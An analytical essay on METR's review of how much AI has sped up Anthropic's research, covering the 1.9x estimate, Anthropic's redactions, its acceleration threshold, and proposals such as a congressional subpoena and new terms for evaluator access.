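Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. He had always doubted this, but the public data were consistent with it. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. On one account, the rate rose to 19 points a year in October 2025. On the other, it stayed at 10, but Anthropic gained an extra 4.5 points all at once in April 2026. Both accounts put the best model in April 9.5 points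 above the October 2025 level. By October 2026, the gain would be 19 points on the first account and 14.5 on the second. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the best models trained between April and October, which Anthropic had not released.

About six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure, 1.9, was higher because it included the unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's interval, so readers of the system cards learned less from the review about the size of the acceleration than about its causes and how long it might last.

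Test scores for unreleased models also don't fully show how much those models speed up research. Peter Wildeford remarked that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do, so they can accomplish far more with the same model. His number is rough, but it is a reason to ask for figures on spending and internal use as well as test scores, and METR received both.

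### The August report and Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a policy for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

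On the same day as its main report, METR published an assessment titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading both versions of the August report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

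This is the case's best evidence that confidential disclosure works. Readers of the August report had no way to tell that it understated the acceleration. METR could tell because it had seen the private data, and Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from saying so.

However, the correction came late. METR's review was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, the date it uses for the models. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. It had also finished training at least two more models.

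Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR carried out the review, thought it already had, based on their report and Anthropic's policy. If the threshold refers to total progress, the statistical interval around the estimate of 1.9 extends well to either side of 2. If it counts only the speed-up caused by AI, the answer also depends on METR's 80 per cent estimate.

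| Total pace, relative to the earlier rate | Pace without AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

Only the highest of METR's three figures would put AI's own contribution above two. The calculation excludes any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so AI's full effect may be larger. A regulator deciding whether Anthropic's stricter security measures were due would want to see how METR arrived at 80 per cent, but Anthropic removed most of that reasoning.

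### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR had said that no redactions were important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. This time Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

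The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data that METR received. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

| Finding | What readers can examine | What they must take from METR |
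|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress is 1.9 times as fast | Tests of released models, and METR's estimate with its interval | The scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in compute was not the cause | METR's statement of confidence | Anthropic's records of training compute |
| AI probably caused most of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and polls, which METR itself finds hard to interpret | Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent |
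| No bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | The kinds of bottleneck that METR considered | The analysis of each one |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public version of that report | The private version and the internal data |

The rows run roughly from the easiest finding to check to the hardest, except for the second row. Anthropic had already published most of the easiest finding. METR was least sure of its views on AI's contribution and on bottlenecks, where readers can also see the least evidence.

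Readers can infer something from METR's change of mind about evidence they can't see. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose a reviewer put the chance that the pace had doubled at 20% before seeing the evidence and 75% afterwards. The odds of a doubling rose from 1:4 to 3:1, so the reviewer must have found the evidence 12 times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't. A reader who trusts the reviewer can multiply their own initial odds by 12 without seeing the evidence.

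The public has to trust that Anthropic did not choose its data to give a particular impression, and METR did receive most of what it asked for. The public also has to trust that METR interpreted the data well, which is harder to assume when much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. If a few members thought the evidence pointed to 1.3, the public can't read their reasons and judge whether they were right.

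Some of the findings will become easier to check over time. Outsiders can test Models 2, 3 and 4 if Anthropic releases them, and by November 2027 they will know whether progress ran into a bottleneck. These checks will help people judge how far to trust METR's next review, but they will come too late for anyone who has to act on this one.

### Calls for the rest of the evidence

Cotra and Mowshowitz had wanted other developers to follow OpenAI in publishing their losses. The curve Anthropic released on 4 December lets readers look for changes in the pace of pretraining without relying on METR, but it can't show how much AI contributed.

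McCandlish had promised that Anthropic's own analysis would go beyond a curve. According to ETV Bharat, it was to cover the speed of progress inside the company, how the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities) and new steps on safety and security. Such an analysis could answer the question about the threshold if it gave Anthropic's estimate of AI's contribution, with a range and an explanation of how the company measured it. Anthropic could publish all of this without naming the research methods that AI had helped to improve.

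The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed, and wants members to see the full METR report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject. A subpoena would give the evidence to people who can change the law, and a committee could read it in private without revealing it to competitors. Anthropic would also lose control over the redactions, since a company can't normally refuse a congressional subpoena just because a document contains trade secrets.

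Congress would find the report difficult to use. After 11 weeks of work, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and a committee's staff would need their help to understand it. A subpoena might also discourage the next company from letting an evaluator write a candid 100-page report. That risk is serious as long as such reviews are voluntary, which is a reason to make them compulsory before relying on subpoenas. For now, NDTV notes, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

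Anthropic's plan to go public raises a different legal question. By late October it had filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Mowshowitz mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and it intended to list its shares in November. Under Regulation FD, an American rule, a listed company that gives important information to investors or analysts generally has to give it to the public as well. The rule makes an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a listed company could still arrange a review like METR's, but the reviewers would have to avoid trading on what they learned.

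Securities law is more likely to make companies cautious about what they publish. A figure for algorithmic efficiency could move the share price, and a forecast for the next model could lead to a lawsuit if it proved wrong. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for its redactions. Still, lawyers at any company about to sell shares would have reason to advise against publishing a capability forecast, even if a regulator would find it useful. None of these rules stops a company from publishing an accurate figure to everyone at once.

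### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

The terms of METR's review were already out of date when the report appeared. In mid-October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported concerns among researchers and evaluators that leading AI companies could have too much influence over independent reviews. A company could influence a review by restricting what evaluators published or controlling their access to sensitive information.

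On 15 October, while the review was still under way, Anthropic announced a new arrangement that gave six METR employees office space, company computers and broadly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

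McCandlish said that the acceleration review had begun well before this arrangement and was separate from it, which explains why Anthropic could still redact anything non-public in November. The change matters because an unlimited right to redact can have much the same effect as a veto. Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, which a veto could have stopped, but redacted much of what a sceptical reader would have needed to be persuaded.

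In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as the company does, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Unless a law requires that access, Anthropic can still end it.

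The new terms could have made much of the November evidence public. An annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is not customer data, legal advice or a detail of architecture, and neither is a judgement about whether Anthropic is running short of training data. But the published list of areas may not be complete, and in the same announcement Anthropic says it can't share compute and training information publicly. If METR repeats its analysis under the new terms, Anthropic will have to decide whether a growth rate counts as training information.
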